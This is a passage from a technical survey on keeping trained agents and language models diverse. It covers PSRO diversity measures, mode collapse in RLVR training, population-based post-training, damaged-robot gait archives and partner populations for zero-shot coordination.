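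Perez Nieves and colleagues turn the idea into a number that training can increase. If M is the payoff table, with a row for each policy and a column for each opponent, they define

L = MMᵀ

Diversity = Tr(I − (L + I)⁻¹)

Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped, I is the identity matrix, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. Each entry of L compares the rows of two policies. The formula comes from determinantal point processes, which are rules for drawing a random subset in which similar items rarely appear together. The diversity of a population is the expected number of policies in such a subset, called its *expected cardinality*. If many policies have nearly the same results, most draws include only a few of them.

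For example, suppose the opponents are rock, paper and scissors. A population with only rock has the row (0, −1, 1) and a diversity of 0.67. Adding a second copy of rock raises this to 0.80, while adding paper instead raises it to 1.25. The copy adds a little diversity here, whereas in the gamescape it adds nothing. These gains also depend on the scale of the payoffs: if every win were worth 10 instead of 1, the copy would add only 0.002 and paper 0.99.

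A new policy then trains to maximise

expected payoff against the opponents' mixture + τ × Diversity(population with the new policy)

where τ sets how much diversity counts. Perez Nieves and colleagues prove that a policy found this way always enlarges the gamescape. They tested the method on a table of results among 888 AlphaStar policies, using exploitability, which is how much an opponent could gain by playing the best response. Their method reached the lowest exploitability of those compared, with fewer than 50 policies, while ordinary and rectified PSRO stopped improving. On games from 27 other tables it did at least as well as the alternatives. In these tests it only had to choose mixtures of policies that already existed, however, which is much easier than training new StarCraft agents.

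### How many opponents a game needs

Some games don't need a large population. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that in the games people enjoy playing, most cycles occur among players of middling skill. There are many ways to be mediocre, but few ways to play extremely well or to lose to everyone. If height represents skill and width the variety of styles that counter one another, the game is shaped like a spinning top.

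Suppose wrestlers come in several skill levels, each with its own chargers, leaners and sidesteppers, and every wrestler beats everyone from a lower level. An amateur that trains only against an amateur leaner can win by becoming an amateur charger, without gaining skill. A wrestler that beats all three amateur styles must come from a higher level. Czarnecki and colleagues prove more generally that if a population includes every style in one group of comparable strength, anything that beats the whole population belongs to a stronger group.

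One test of population size used tables of results from about 1,000 agents per game. The population started with the weakest agents, and at each step the weakest agent that beat the population on average replaced its oldest member. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size almost all runs on real games reached the best strategies. One member was enough in an artificial game where ratings fully determine the results, while no population size was enough in one made entirely of cycles.

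Studies of real matches support the spinning-top shape. *JiangJun (2023)* finds it in Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with the most cycling at middle ratings. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess (2021)* finds that the population size needed doesn't always match the size of the largest group of styles that counter one another. This makes it hard to calculate the right population size in advance, and Czarnecki and colleagues know of no simple way to do so for a large game.

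A population of opponents cannot cover every possible style. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, although these are contrived players that use their opening moves to signal who they are and then win or lose accordingly. The population needs to cover the styles near the agent's current level. Starting with a strong agent, trained on human games or built with a search algorithm, reduces the number of opponents needed because it skips the skill levels where styles vary most. That may be one reason human data helped AlphaStar so much.

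### When the agent has no choices left

More varied opponents can't make up for an ability that an agent lacks. In *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Kujur (2026) trained agents on Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and a single round of betting. Halfway through training, Kujur removed one player's ability to bet or call, so it could only check or fold. Its opponent could then win the stake in every hand by betting.

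Under self-play, the restricted player's result fell from about −0.05 per hand to −0.927. With PSRO and a population of five policies, it was −0.418, averaged over three runs. The varied population cut the loss by more than half, but the player still did far worse than before.

The restricted player lost less because its opponents had specialised less in exploiting it. It has no decisions to make, so it can't have learned a better defence. Against a fixed opponent that was trained for the ordinary game and never adapted to the restriction, it lost only 0.228. Kujur writes that larger populations steadily improved the result, but the losses rose with population size, from 0.275 for three policies to 0.418 for five and 0.598 for 15. Leaving the player one real decision, whether to call or fold, did prevent the collapse, and it then lost only 0.065 under plain self-play. The study is therefore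 weak evidence that PSRO makes an agent more robust, since a smaller loss in training may only mean that the opponents were weaker.

### One policy in a varied world

Self-play driving is the strongest argument for training without a population. In 2025 Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a driving policy in a simulator called Gigaflow without human examples, a league, exploiters or a table of payoffs. According to *SHRED (2026)*, one shared policy controlled the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving (2026)* reports more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a vehicle collided or left the road.

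Their single policy could still behave in different ways, because it received extra inputs, including settings for how much different rewards counted. A driver could therefore meet copies of itself with different priorities. The training also randomised the driving conditions. *Pictura (2026)*, which rebuilds much of this simulator, notes that self-play produces robust driving only at a very large scale and in a world varied enough to force the policy to generalise. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* tried to reproduce the approach and did not match the original performance, but it confirmed that changing the reward settings produced the intended range of behaviour.

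*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games (2026)* describes similar methods for games, which store a whole PSRO population in one network and use an extra input to select which member plays. This saves computation because the members share most of what they learn. The driving result shows that a range of opponents doesn't require separate networks, but it leaves open whether identical opponents would have been enough. Testing that would require training the same policy with its reward settings and the driving conditions held fixed.

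Driving is also an easier case than StarCraft. Two drivers usually both want to avoid a crash, so one seldom gains at the other's expense, and there is less reason to expect endless cycles of counter-strategies. It is harder to handle drivers who follow other conventions, but the figure of 3 million kilometres comes from traffic made up of the policy's own copies. *SPACeR (2025)* warns that policies trained this way can drift away from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with people. *TerraZero (2026)* adds that Gigaflow used only synthetic maps and gave all its agents the same dynamics.

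*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations (2026)* describes two related methods from other researchers. One keeps self-play close to a reference policy based on human driving. The other trained agents on thousands of recorded traffic scenes from Waymo, a self-driving car company, and those agents reached their goals more than 99% of the time with few collisions. Both methods got their extra variety or realism from data about human traffic, much as AlphaStar got its variety from human games.

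## Diversity in the training of language models

Most language-model training improves a single model rather than a population, but that model can answer the same question in many ways. Training on rewards changes how often it gives each answer, and a few kinds of answer can replace the rest, much as one lineage can fill a PBT population.

### Selection among one model's answers

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For each question, the model samples a group of answers, often eight or 16, and a program scores each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets a value of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes answers with positive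 values more likely and those with negative values less likely. All right answers in a group get the same value, regardless of how often the model has given them before.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this process to natural selection, which the replicator equation describes:

dqᵢ/dt = qᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Here qᵢ is the share of answers of kind i, rᵢ is their reward and r̄ is the average reward. Suppose a model answers a database question correctly with a join 30% of the time and with a subquery 10% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. The average reward is 0.4, so both correct strategies grow at the same relative rate, 0.6. Joins stay three times as common as subqueries as the wrong answers disappear.

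The usual training objective gives no reason for the ratio to change either. It often includes a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) points out that the optimal policy under this penalty multiplies the probability of every right answer to a question by the same factor. Models still become less diverse in practice, so the cause must lie in how training moves towards that optimum.

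One cause is that ordinary gradient ascent doesn't follow the replicator equation, which *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) calls an idealised simplification. Gradient ascent changes logits, the numbers that a model converts into probabilities, at a rate of qᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). In the example, joins and subqueries earn the same reward, but the logit for joins rises by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and the logit for subqueries by only 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, because joins are more common. After one step of size 1, joins are 3.4 times as common as subqueries, up from three times.

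Chance adds to this. *Rate or Fate?* likens the noise from sampling a finite group to genetic drift, and finds that the typical size of this noise shrinks with the square root of the group size, so quadrupling the group halves it. In groups of eight, the subquery is absent 43% of the time, and when it is absent, joins can become more likely while subqueries get no direct reinforcement.

### Where the analogy with a population fails

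When PBT overwrites the last hopping walker, no copy of its weights remains in the population. A language model's rare strategies do not disappear in this way, because the model generally gives every possible answer a probability above zero. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) therefore defines collapse as a concentration of probability on fewer correct strategies.

A rare strategy's chance of being sampled may be too small to matter. A strategy with a probability of 1% is missing from about 92% of groups of eight sampled answers, and training can't reinforce an answer that isn't sampled. As a strategy gets rarer, both its chance of appearing and its expected contribution to the gradient approach zero.

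A language model's answers share one set of weights, so reinforcing one can change the probability of others, whereas copying a good member of a population doesn't make a bad one fitter. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that RLVR tends to reinforce whatever the original model already found likely, even when it is wrong. On questions where right answers are rare, training can therefore strengthen a confident mistake. The most common correct strategy doesn't always become dominant either. Moussa and colleagues found that trained models sometimes settled on an approach that the original model had rarely used.

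### How narrow trained models become

To measure the loss of correct alternatives, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built ModeBench, a benchmark of problems with several right answers. Its tasks include colouring graphs, reaching a target number by arithmetic and writing Python code. The program that checks an answer also identifies which solution it is, so rewording an answer doesn't count as a new solution. Their measure is the chance that two correct answers to a question are different solutions:

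1 − Σ q_c²

where q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c. If three-quarters of the correct queries use a join and a quarter use a subquery, the measure is 1 − 0.5625 − 0.0625 = 0.375. Unlike U@k, it doesn't rise merely because more answers are correct.

For Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, diversity fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across three training algorithms and five kinds of problem. The largest drop was in Python, where the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training and only 22 after training with one variant of GRPO.

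Leading commercial models also give a narrow range of answers. Across the three easiest levels of ModeBench, seven of them answered 99.1% of questions correctly, with an average diversity of 0.232. The most diverse model with fewer than two billion parameters scored 0.570 for diversity but answered only 27.3% correctly. Asking a model the same question more times helps little. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found between one and four solutions to Python problems in 512 attempts, although the problems had several hundred solutions on average. Combining answers from two different models covered more solutions than either model did alone, which is consistent with the benefit of mixing models in Core War.

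The results on commercial models don't isolate RLVR as the cause, because d'Aliberti and colleagues could test those models only after training. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) describes a trade-off among accuracy, consistency and coverage in open models. It has a similar limitation, because developers don't disclose exactly what data they used. The before-and-after experiments on small models are stronger evidence.

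### Lost abilities or rarer ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it better at those it could already solve. Much of the argument rests on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Training usually raises pass@1, but the original model often does better when each model gets hundreds of attempts. Some researchers conclude that training adds no new reasoning ability and narrows what the model can do.

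Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that this overall decline hides real gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of mathematics problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

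Their explanation is that most of the training effort goes to problems the model no longer needs to train on. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated chance of solving it at least once in 256 is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256 but still concentrates the model's answers. By the end of the run, 64.3% of the training weight was on problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16.0%. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on the difficult benchmarks.

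This is good evidence that RLVR doesn't have to lower pass@256, but it doesn't show that the model gained wholly new abilities. A problem that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256, so an ability that seems new may be an old one that became more likely. Likewise, an ability that seems lost may only have become rare. If the chance of a solution falls from one in 100 to one in 10,000, finding it takes about 100 times as many attempts, so a rare ability can be little more useful to a user than a lost one.

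Chen and colleagues' remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating, weights each problem by how much a higher chance of success on it would raise pass@k. With their default settings, a problem with no correct answers out of eight gets a weight of 6.0, one with a single correct answer gets 2.1, and one with four or more gets zero. The comparison method in the table already helps to preserve diversity, because it learns more from wrong answers than from right ones.

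| Training | OlympiadBench pass@1 | OlympiadBench pass@256 | MinervaMath pass@1 | MinervaMath pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| Comparison method, 20 epochs | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| Comparison method, 5 epochs | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 37.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% | 81.1% |

Stopping after five epochs recovers much of the lost coverage and needs no new algorithm, so it is worth trying first. All these results come from one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters, and none measures the variety of correct answers.

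### Rewarding variety or staying close to the original

Other remedies change the reward or the penalty. The simplest is to reward entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many outputs. But a model can raise its entropy by varying its wording while using the same strategy every time. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* makes the converse point that a model has not collapsed if its wording becomes more uniform but its mix of strategies stays the same.

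A novelty reward targets differences between answers more directly. This matters most when nobody has the correct answers and a model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own samples. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) shows that the reward for an answer then grows with its frequency, which is the opposite of fitness sharing. If two answers have shares of 60% and 40%, the first grows and the second shrinks, whichever is right. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) combines majority voting with a novelty reward. Entropy fell sharply at first, as it did with voting alone, but later recovered along with accuracy on new problems. The model trained by voting alone kept producing a narrow range of outputs.

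Set-level methods reward an answer for what it adds to the group of answers sampled with it. SetPO, for example, gives each answer a bonus based on how much it increases the variety of meanings in the group. In a comparison on ModeBench, d'Aliberti and colleagues found that several broadly similar methods helped on particular tasks but not consistently. One of them, GAPO, raised the effective number of solutions to 2.9 times that of its control on a task about combining ingredients. None of these methods can reward a strategy that the model never samples.

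A stronger KL penalty keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. When d'Aliberti and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, accuracy generally fell as diversity rose. The penalty did better than their own method on two tasks where the original model already gave varied answers, but it can't add variety that the original model lacks.

Re:Max, a method developed by d'Aliberti and colleagues, stores one correct example of each solution that the model finds during training. It then repeatedly trains the model on all the stored solutions to a problem with equal weight, so a solution found once counts as much as one found 100 times. In a model with half a billion parameters, Re:Max raised pass@8 by 90% relative to a variant of GRPO and gave 1.9 times as many effective solutions, combined over five tasks. When the researchers removed an option from a task, such as one of the colours, models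 trained with replay were also more likely to produce a valid alternative among eight answers.

Equal weighting contributed to the gains. Replaying solutions in proportion to how often the model had found them preserved less diversity, most clearly on three of the five tasks. Re:Max uses no more sampled answers than the methods it was compared with, but it makes an extra training update on stored answers.

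### EliteReplay

Re:Max can store only solutions that turn up during training, when rare ones may already be disappearing. Moussa and colleagues propose EliteReplay, which collects solutions before training starts.

1. **Sample.** The original model answers each of 1,000 database questions eight times. A program keeps the queries that return the right result.
2. **Label.** A second language model uses the correct queries to list 24 general approaches, such as filtering after a join. The approach and the query's structure determine its cell in the archive for that question.
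3. **Search.** In each of eight rounds, the original model makes eight attempts to solve the question with approaches it has rarely or never used there. It usually sees an earlier correct query as a starting point. Correct queries enter the archive as in MAP-Elites, with shorter ones counting as better.
4. **Train.** GRPO trains the model on 5,000 questions, including the original 1,000. At each step, the model also practises reproducing 128 queries from the archive, with a weight of 5% in the training objective.

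The search generated 72,000 queries, of which 38,139 were correct, and increased the number of filled cells from 1,132 to 2,708. Moussa and colleagues chose 1,500 of the stored queries for replay. The finished model needs no archive or search when it answers questions.

They compared EliteReplay with GRPO, SetPO, DPH-F and MaxRL. DPH-F penalises departures from the original model on questions that model already answers reliably, which here were only 301 of the 5,000. MaxRL gives more weight to hard questions. All the trained models reached a pass@1 of 52% to 56% on BIRD, up from 25.3% for the original model. MaxRL and EliteReplay kept pass@128 at about its original level, while GRPO, SetPO and DPH-F lost several points.

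EliteReplay and MaxRL had similar pass@128, but EliteReplay produced 9.1 distinct correct strategies per question, compared with 6.2 for MaxRL. It also retained 62% of the original model's strategies, while the other methods retained between 34% and 39%. On Spider, whose databases were not in the training data, EliteReplay produced 9.4 strategies, compared with 5.3 for the best alternative.

Extra strategies are useful when a question is ambiguous. In AmbiQT, for example, a request for the average earnings of poker players could mean calculating the average from individual earnings or looking up an average already stored in the database. With 128 answers per question, EliteReplay covered both interpretations for 27.0% of 500 questions, compared with 14.2% for the best alternative and 4.2% for GRPO. The original model covered both for 37.0%, so EliteReplay closed more than half the gap between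 the best alternative and the original model but still lost some useful variety.

Moussa and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered, using BIRD.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@128 | Distinct correct strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EliteReplay | 52.5% | 74.8% | 9.1 |
| Replay of ordinary correct samples | 51.7% | 75.6% | 7.4 |
| Training on the archive first, then GRPO alone | 56.9% | 68.5% | 3.0 |

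GRPO alone also produced 3.0 strategies, so showing the model the archive before reinforcement learning had no lasting effect on this measure. Replay during training was necessary for the gain. Replaying ordinary correct samples accounted for 4.4 of the 6.1 strategies that EliteReplay gained over GRPO, and the quality-diversity search added the other 1.7. The ordinary samples came from the same number of attempts, so the extra 1.7 isn't just a result of generating more queries.

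An engineer can therefore start by replaying correct answers from the original model and add a search only if rare strategies matter. The evidence so far comes from one 4-billion-parameter model trained on database queries. On an unrelated mathematics test, replay raised pass@1 from 28.3% to 35.5%, while three of the four other methods reduced it. This result is encouraging, but pass@1 measures accuracy rather than variety.

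### Eight learners with different settings

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* applies PBT to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), training several language models together as a population. In the main experiments with this method, called PBPT, eight learners start from the same model, and five of them get slightly altered settings.

PBPT compares learners after equal running time, because settings affect how long a training step takes. It can change only learners in the bottom quarter, and the change depends on how far each one trails the best learner. Suppose the best learner scores 80% on the validation questions and the standard deviation among learners is two points. A learner in the bottom quarter that trails by 1.6 to 4 points keeps its weights but gets altered settings. One that trails by more than 4 points copies a stronger learner's weights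 and gets an altered mixture of both learners' settings. These thresholds reduce copying based on noisy scores.

The comparison group consisted of eight learners that trained independently. Each group used the same hardware and a total of 2,112 GPU-hours. The table gives accuracy on the Enigmata puzzles over the last fifth of training. The last two columns show the test scores of the learners that did best and worst on the validation questions.

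| Starting settings | Training | Average of eight | Best learner | Worst learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Independent | 75.4% | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Tuned | PBPT without altered settings | 77.7% | 77.8% | 77.5% |
| Tuned | PBPT | 77.6% | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Poor | Independent | 40.9% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Poor | PBPT without altered settings | 70.1% | 70.5% | 69.7% |
| Poor | PBPT | 76.4% | 76.7% | 75.8% |

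PBPT is most useful when nobody knows good settings. With tuned settings, it mainly improved the weaker learners, and the best learner gained 0.1 points. Gains were larger on some other tasks. On Nemotron, a mixture of mathematics, programming and other questions, the average score rose from 49.3% to 60.6% and the best learner's score from 56.8% to 62.0%. But on the harder test set of AppWorld, where agents write code to complete everyday tasks, the best PBPT learner scored 64.2%, below the best independent learner's 68.4%.

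The PBPT paper tracks learning rates, group sizes and training algorithms, and finds that the population kept exploring different settings. It does not measure, in the main text or appendices, whether the learners solve puzzles in different ways, so the gains above do not show that PBPT preserves behavioural diversity.

The appendices give some reasons to suspect that the learners don't stay diverse. The Enigmata run with eight learners included 82 replacements. If each replacement copied one random learner over another, about 49 would be enough, on average, for all eight to descend from the same learner, and favouring strong learners should reduce that number. Some replacements restored old checkpoints, so this estimate is rough. In a run with 16 learners, accuracy also rose as entropy fell, with a rank correlation of −0.71. Lower entropy may reflect fewer mistakes as well as fewer strategies,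 so measuring U@k for each learner and for the whole group would be a better test.

### Teachers and students

PBPT's learners all train on a fixed set of problems. In self-play, language models can also write the problems, and a lack of variety then affects what they learn next. Absolute Zero Reasoner, which much of this work builds on, uses one model to propose and solve programming problems. A program checks the answers by running the code.

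Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026), in *PopuLoRA*, divide these roles between four teachers and four students. All eight share one fixed model with 7 billion parameters, and each trains only an adapter, a small set of additional weights. A student gets 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted one. If the student solves a valid problem in a fraction ρ of its attempts, the teacher's reward is

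1 − ρ if ρ > 0, and 0 if ρ = 0

The teacher receives a penalty of 1 for an invalid problem. If the student solves a problem in two of eight attempts, the teacher receives a reward of 0.75. The teacher receives no reward for a problem that the student always or never solves, so the reward does not encourage impossible problems.

The method pairs teachers and students of similar strength more often, as in prioritised self-play. Every ten training steps, it replaces the weakest teacher and the weakest student with altered copies or combinations of stronger ones.

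For comparison, Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained a single agent that set problems for itself. Its programs became shorter and, on average, less complex, and it soon solved nearly everything it proposed. Their example from step 100, chosen as the most trivial valid problem, was a function that only multiplied a number by three. The teachers' programs became more complex and kept filling new cells in an archive of program structures.

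The table gives average scores in percent, with teachers before students. The last column combines three programming and seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Agents | LiveCodeBench | Mathematics | All ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent in both roles | 16.5 | 37.1 | 42.3 |
| One teacher, one student | 16.6 / 17.3 | 39.9 / 40.4 | 44.9 / 45.4 |
| Four teachers, four students | 27.1 / 27.4 | 39.0 / 39.8 | 44.9 / 45.5 |
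| Eight teachers, eight students, half the training | 21.1 / 20.9 | 36.5 / 36.4 | 42.6 / 42.5 |

One teacher and one student were enough to avoid the drift to trivial problems, and they scored almost as well overall as four pairs. Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that separating the roles is the main cause of the improvement. The larger population did much better on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, but the single pair averaged about one point more on the other nine benchmarks. The evidence for having many teachers and students therefore comes mostly from one benchmark.

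Some of the reported gains are also uncertain. The paper's main text says the population scored 11.7% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and the single agent 6.7%, but its detailed table shows the single agent ahead, with 8.3% to the population's 5.8%.

Compute may explain part of the remaining advantage. Each adapter received as much training as the single agent, so four pairs together generated eight times as many answers and made eight times as many updates. Sharing the fixed model kept the increase in running time to 31%, which makes the method practical. However, the experiment doesn't show how well a single agent would have done with eight times the training.

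*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025), an earlier study of Absolute Zero Reasoner, supports the case for separating the roles. Entropy fell during self-play in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but it stayed higher when the model was proposing problems than when it was solving them. Freezing the proposer in the smaller model slowed the decline, probably because only one role was then updating the weights. Changing the reward to favour problems the solver gets right half the time had little effect on entropy and lowered final accuracy by 2%.

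The two studies disagree about whether a single agent's problems become trivial. Chae and colleagues sampled 800 questions from different stages of training, gave them to two fixed models and found that later questions were harder. Creus Castanyer and colleagues measured the structure of the programs and how often the agent solved them while it was still learning. A short program can be hard to reason about, and a rising success rate may reflect a better solver as well as easier problems. The training also differed, and Chae and colleagues tested only one of the three problem types, so the drift to trivial problems may not happen in every version of single-agent self-play.

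## Whether diversity makes trained systems more robust

PopuLoRA's gains may have come partly from extra computation rather than variety, and much of the evidence on robustness has the same problem.

People who call diverse systems robust may mean that a system with many stored behaviours can switch when one stops working. They may also mean that an agent trained with many partners or opponents copes better with a new one, or that training against varied opponents leaves an attacker fewer weaknesses to find. For each claim, it helps to ask whether the comparison system got as much computation as the diverse one, and whether the test varied the same thing as training did.

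### A damaged robot with 13,000 gaits

The best evidence that stored behaviours help comes from a physical robot. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues damaged a six-legged robot and let it search an archive of gaits for one that still worked.

1. **Build the archive.** Before any damage, MAP-Elites tried 40 million gaits on a simulated intact robot. The descriptor was the share of time each leg touched the ground, in five levels. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, of which the search filled about 13,000.
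2. **Choose a gait.** When the real robot slows down, it picks a gait with a high predicted speed, with a small bonus for uncertainty.
3. **Test it.** The robot walks for five seconds, measures its speed and corrects its predictions for that gait and similar ones.
4. **Stop or repeat.** The search ends when a tested gait reaches 90% of the highest speed the robot now predicts for any gait.

The correction in step 3 is what makes the search fast. After one test of gait x₁, the new prediction for another gait x is approximately

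predicted speed of x = simulated speed of x + k(x, x₁) × (measured − simulated speed of x₁)

where k is 1 for identical gaits and approaches 0 as they become less alike. Suppose the simulator predicted 0.30 metres per second and the damaged robot manages 0.10. With the settings that Cully and colleagues used, k is about 0.75 for a gait that differs by a quarter in one leg's contact time, so its predicted speed drops by 0.15. If one leg goes from always touching the ground to never touching it, k is about 0.06 and the prediction barely changes. One bad test can therefore rule out many gaits that rely on a broken leg, while leaving the others in play.

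The table compares the speeds, in metres per second, of a standard hand-designed gait and the gaits the robot found. Each figure in the last column is the median of 40 runs.

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg unpowered | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
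| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four damaged conditions, recovery took a median of 66 seconds and eight tests. Only two of the 240 runs reached the limit of 20 tests without meeting the stopping rule.

The standard gait is a weak comparison because it can't adapt. Cully and colleagues therefore also compared several search methods in a simulator, where they removed each of the robot's six legs in turn.

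| Search method | Speed after 17 tests | Speed after 150 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Archive with predicted speeds | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Random choices from the archive | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Archive without predicted speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Policy gradient within the archive | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Bayesian optimisation without an archive | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Policy gradient without an archive | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Even random choices from the archive worked fairly well, so most of the benefit came from having the archive. But building one archive took two weeks on a 16-core computer, and the methods without an archive had no comparable computation beforehand. A fairer test of diversity would spend the same 40 million simulations on close variants of the fastest gait, or on training one policy with random legs disabled. None of the variants in the table does this. There is also some direct evidence that variety mattered.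 In the example that Cully and colleagues mapped in detail, the gaits that still worked well included those that used the missing leg least, and a set of near-copies of the fastest gait might have contained none of these.

The archive had sorted gaits by leg use before the legs were broken, so the test suited it. But recovery was similar when the archive sorted gaits by body tilt and, in simulation, when it used six features drawn at random from 63.

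An archive still can't help when it lacks a behaviour that works. Cully and colleagues tested an eight-joint robot arm with 14 kinds of damage, running 15 trials of each. In 12 of the conditions, the arm always got within five centimetres of its target. In the other two, it succeeded in 60% and 80% of trials, because the archive didn't contain the movements that would have worked.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a later method, reset-free trial and error, which also prepares an archive with MAP-Elites. The method assumes that some behaviours that work on an intact robot will still work on a damaged one. According to the paper, this holds mainly for complex robots such as humanoids and multi-legged walkers, so there is less reason to expect the results above in simpler robots.

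### Working with a new partner

The six-legged robot could test several gaits before settling on one, but an agent that meets a new partner may have to cooperate at once. Zero-shot coordination means working well with a partner that the agent never met in training.

Ordinary self-play prepares agents badly for working with unfamiliar partners. Suppose two agents earn a reward only if they meet at one of four landmarks. Two copies that train together might learn to always go west. If one of them then meets an agent from another run that always goes east, both fail, even though each performed perfectly in training. In a competitive game, an opponent would soon exploit this habit. But Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that in a cooperative game, neither partner has any reason to leave a convention that works.

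Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), introduced in 2021, is a common remedy. It trains several agents by self-play from different random starts and saves early, middle and final versions of each. It then freezes these partners and trains one new agent, the cooperator, to score well on average with all of them. The different starts are supposed to produce partners with different conventions, and the earlier versions serve as less skilled partners.

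Training policies from different starting points doesn't guarantee that they will learn different conventions. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) trained five populations of four self-play policies on the landmark task. Only one population covered all four landmarks, and in another all four policies settled on the west landmark. The populations covered an average of 2.8 landmarks.

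Chance alone would produce about the same result as the one Teiletche and colleagues call mode collapse. If each of four policies picks one of the four landmarks at random, the expected number of different landmarks is 4 × (1 − 0.75⁴) = 2.7. More runs would help, but slowly. A 95% chance of covering all four landmarks requires 16 independent policies, and most real tasks have far more than four conventions.

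### Partners written by a language model

Teiletche and colleagues propose PopGen, which replaces random starts with a language model's descriptions of how people might behave. The model writes more descriptions than it needs, such as a cook who specialises in putting onions in the pot, and then merges them into a smaller set of good ones. For each description, it writes a short program that controls an agent. A second model assesses how often the agent's play matches the description. If it doesn't match often enough, another model suggests corrections and the first revises the program.

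A cooperator then trains with the finished programs, spending more time with partners it does badly with. In the main experiments, it has four partners and plays 40% of its games with the hardest and 10% with the easiest.

Teiletche and colleagues compared PopGen with FCP and three other ways of making partners. In the landmark task, pairs had to meet. In the others, they gathered food, hunted prey or cooked soup in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. The table gives the average team reward with four new partners per task, over five runs.

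| Training partners | Meeting | Gathering | Hunting | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final self-play policies | 1.01 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 63 |
| FCP | 0.93 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 41 |
| MEP, which rewards different actions | 1.45 | 0.72 | 1.30 | 34 |
| CoMeDi, which rewards incompatible conventions | 1.56 | 0.59 | 1.02 | 86 |
| PopGen | 1.70 | 0.87 | 1.59 | 121 |

PopGen clearly leads in gathering and hunting, but in meeting and cooking its spread between runs overlaps with CoMeDi's. Adding earlier versions of the partners, as FCP does, improved on the final self-play policies only in hunting, and only slightly.

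In the kitchen, the PopGen cooperator changed its role to suit its partner. It served about eight soups per episode with a partner that loaded and started the pot but never served. With partners that only served, it loaded about five onions. The FCP cooperator never loaded an onion with any of the four test partners, so two of them had nothing to serve.

Extra computation probably doesn't explain these gains, because the cooperators all trained for the same number of steps, except possibly CoMeDi's, which used a different training method. Writing a PopGen partner also took only about eight seconds, compared with 48 minutes to train one from a reward function written by a language model.

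The partners' skill is a more serious alternative explanation. Fetching onions and putting them in the pot made up 80% of the recorded subtasks of the 20 self-play policies in the kitchen, and when paired with themselves these policies served almost no soup. An agent trained with such partners is at a disadvantage whether or not they differ from one another. PopGen's partners may have helped partly because some of them could make and serve soup.

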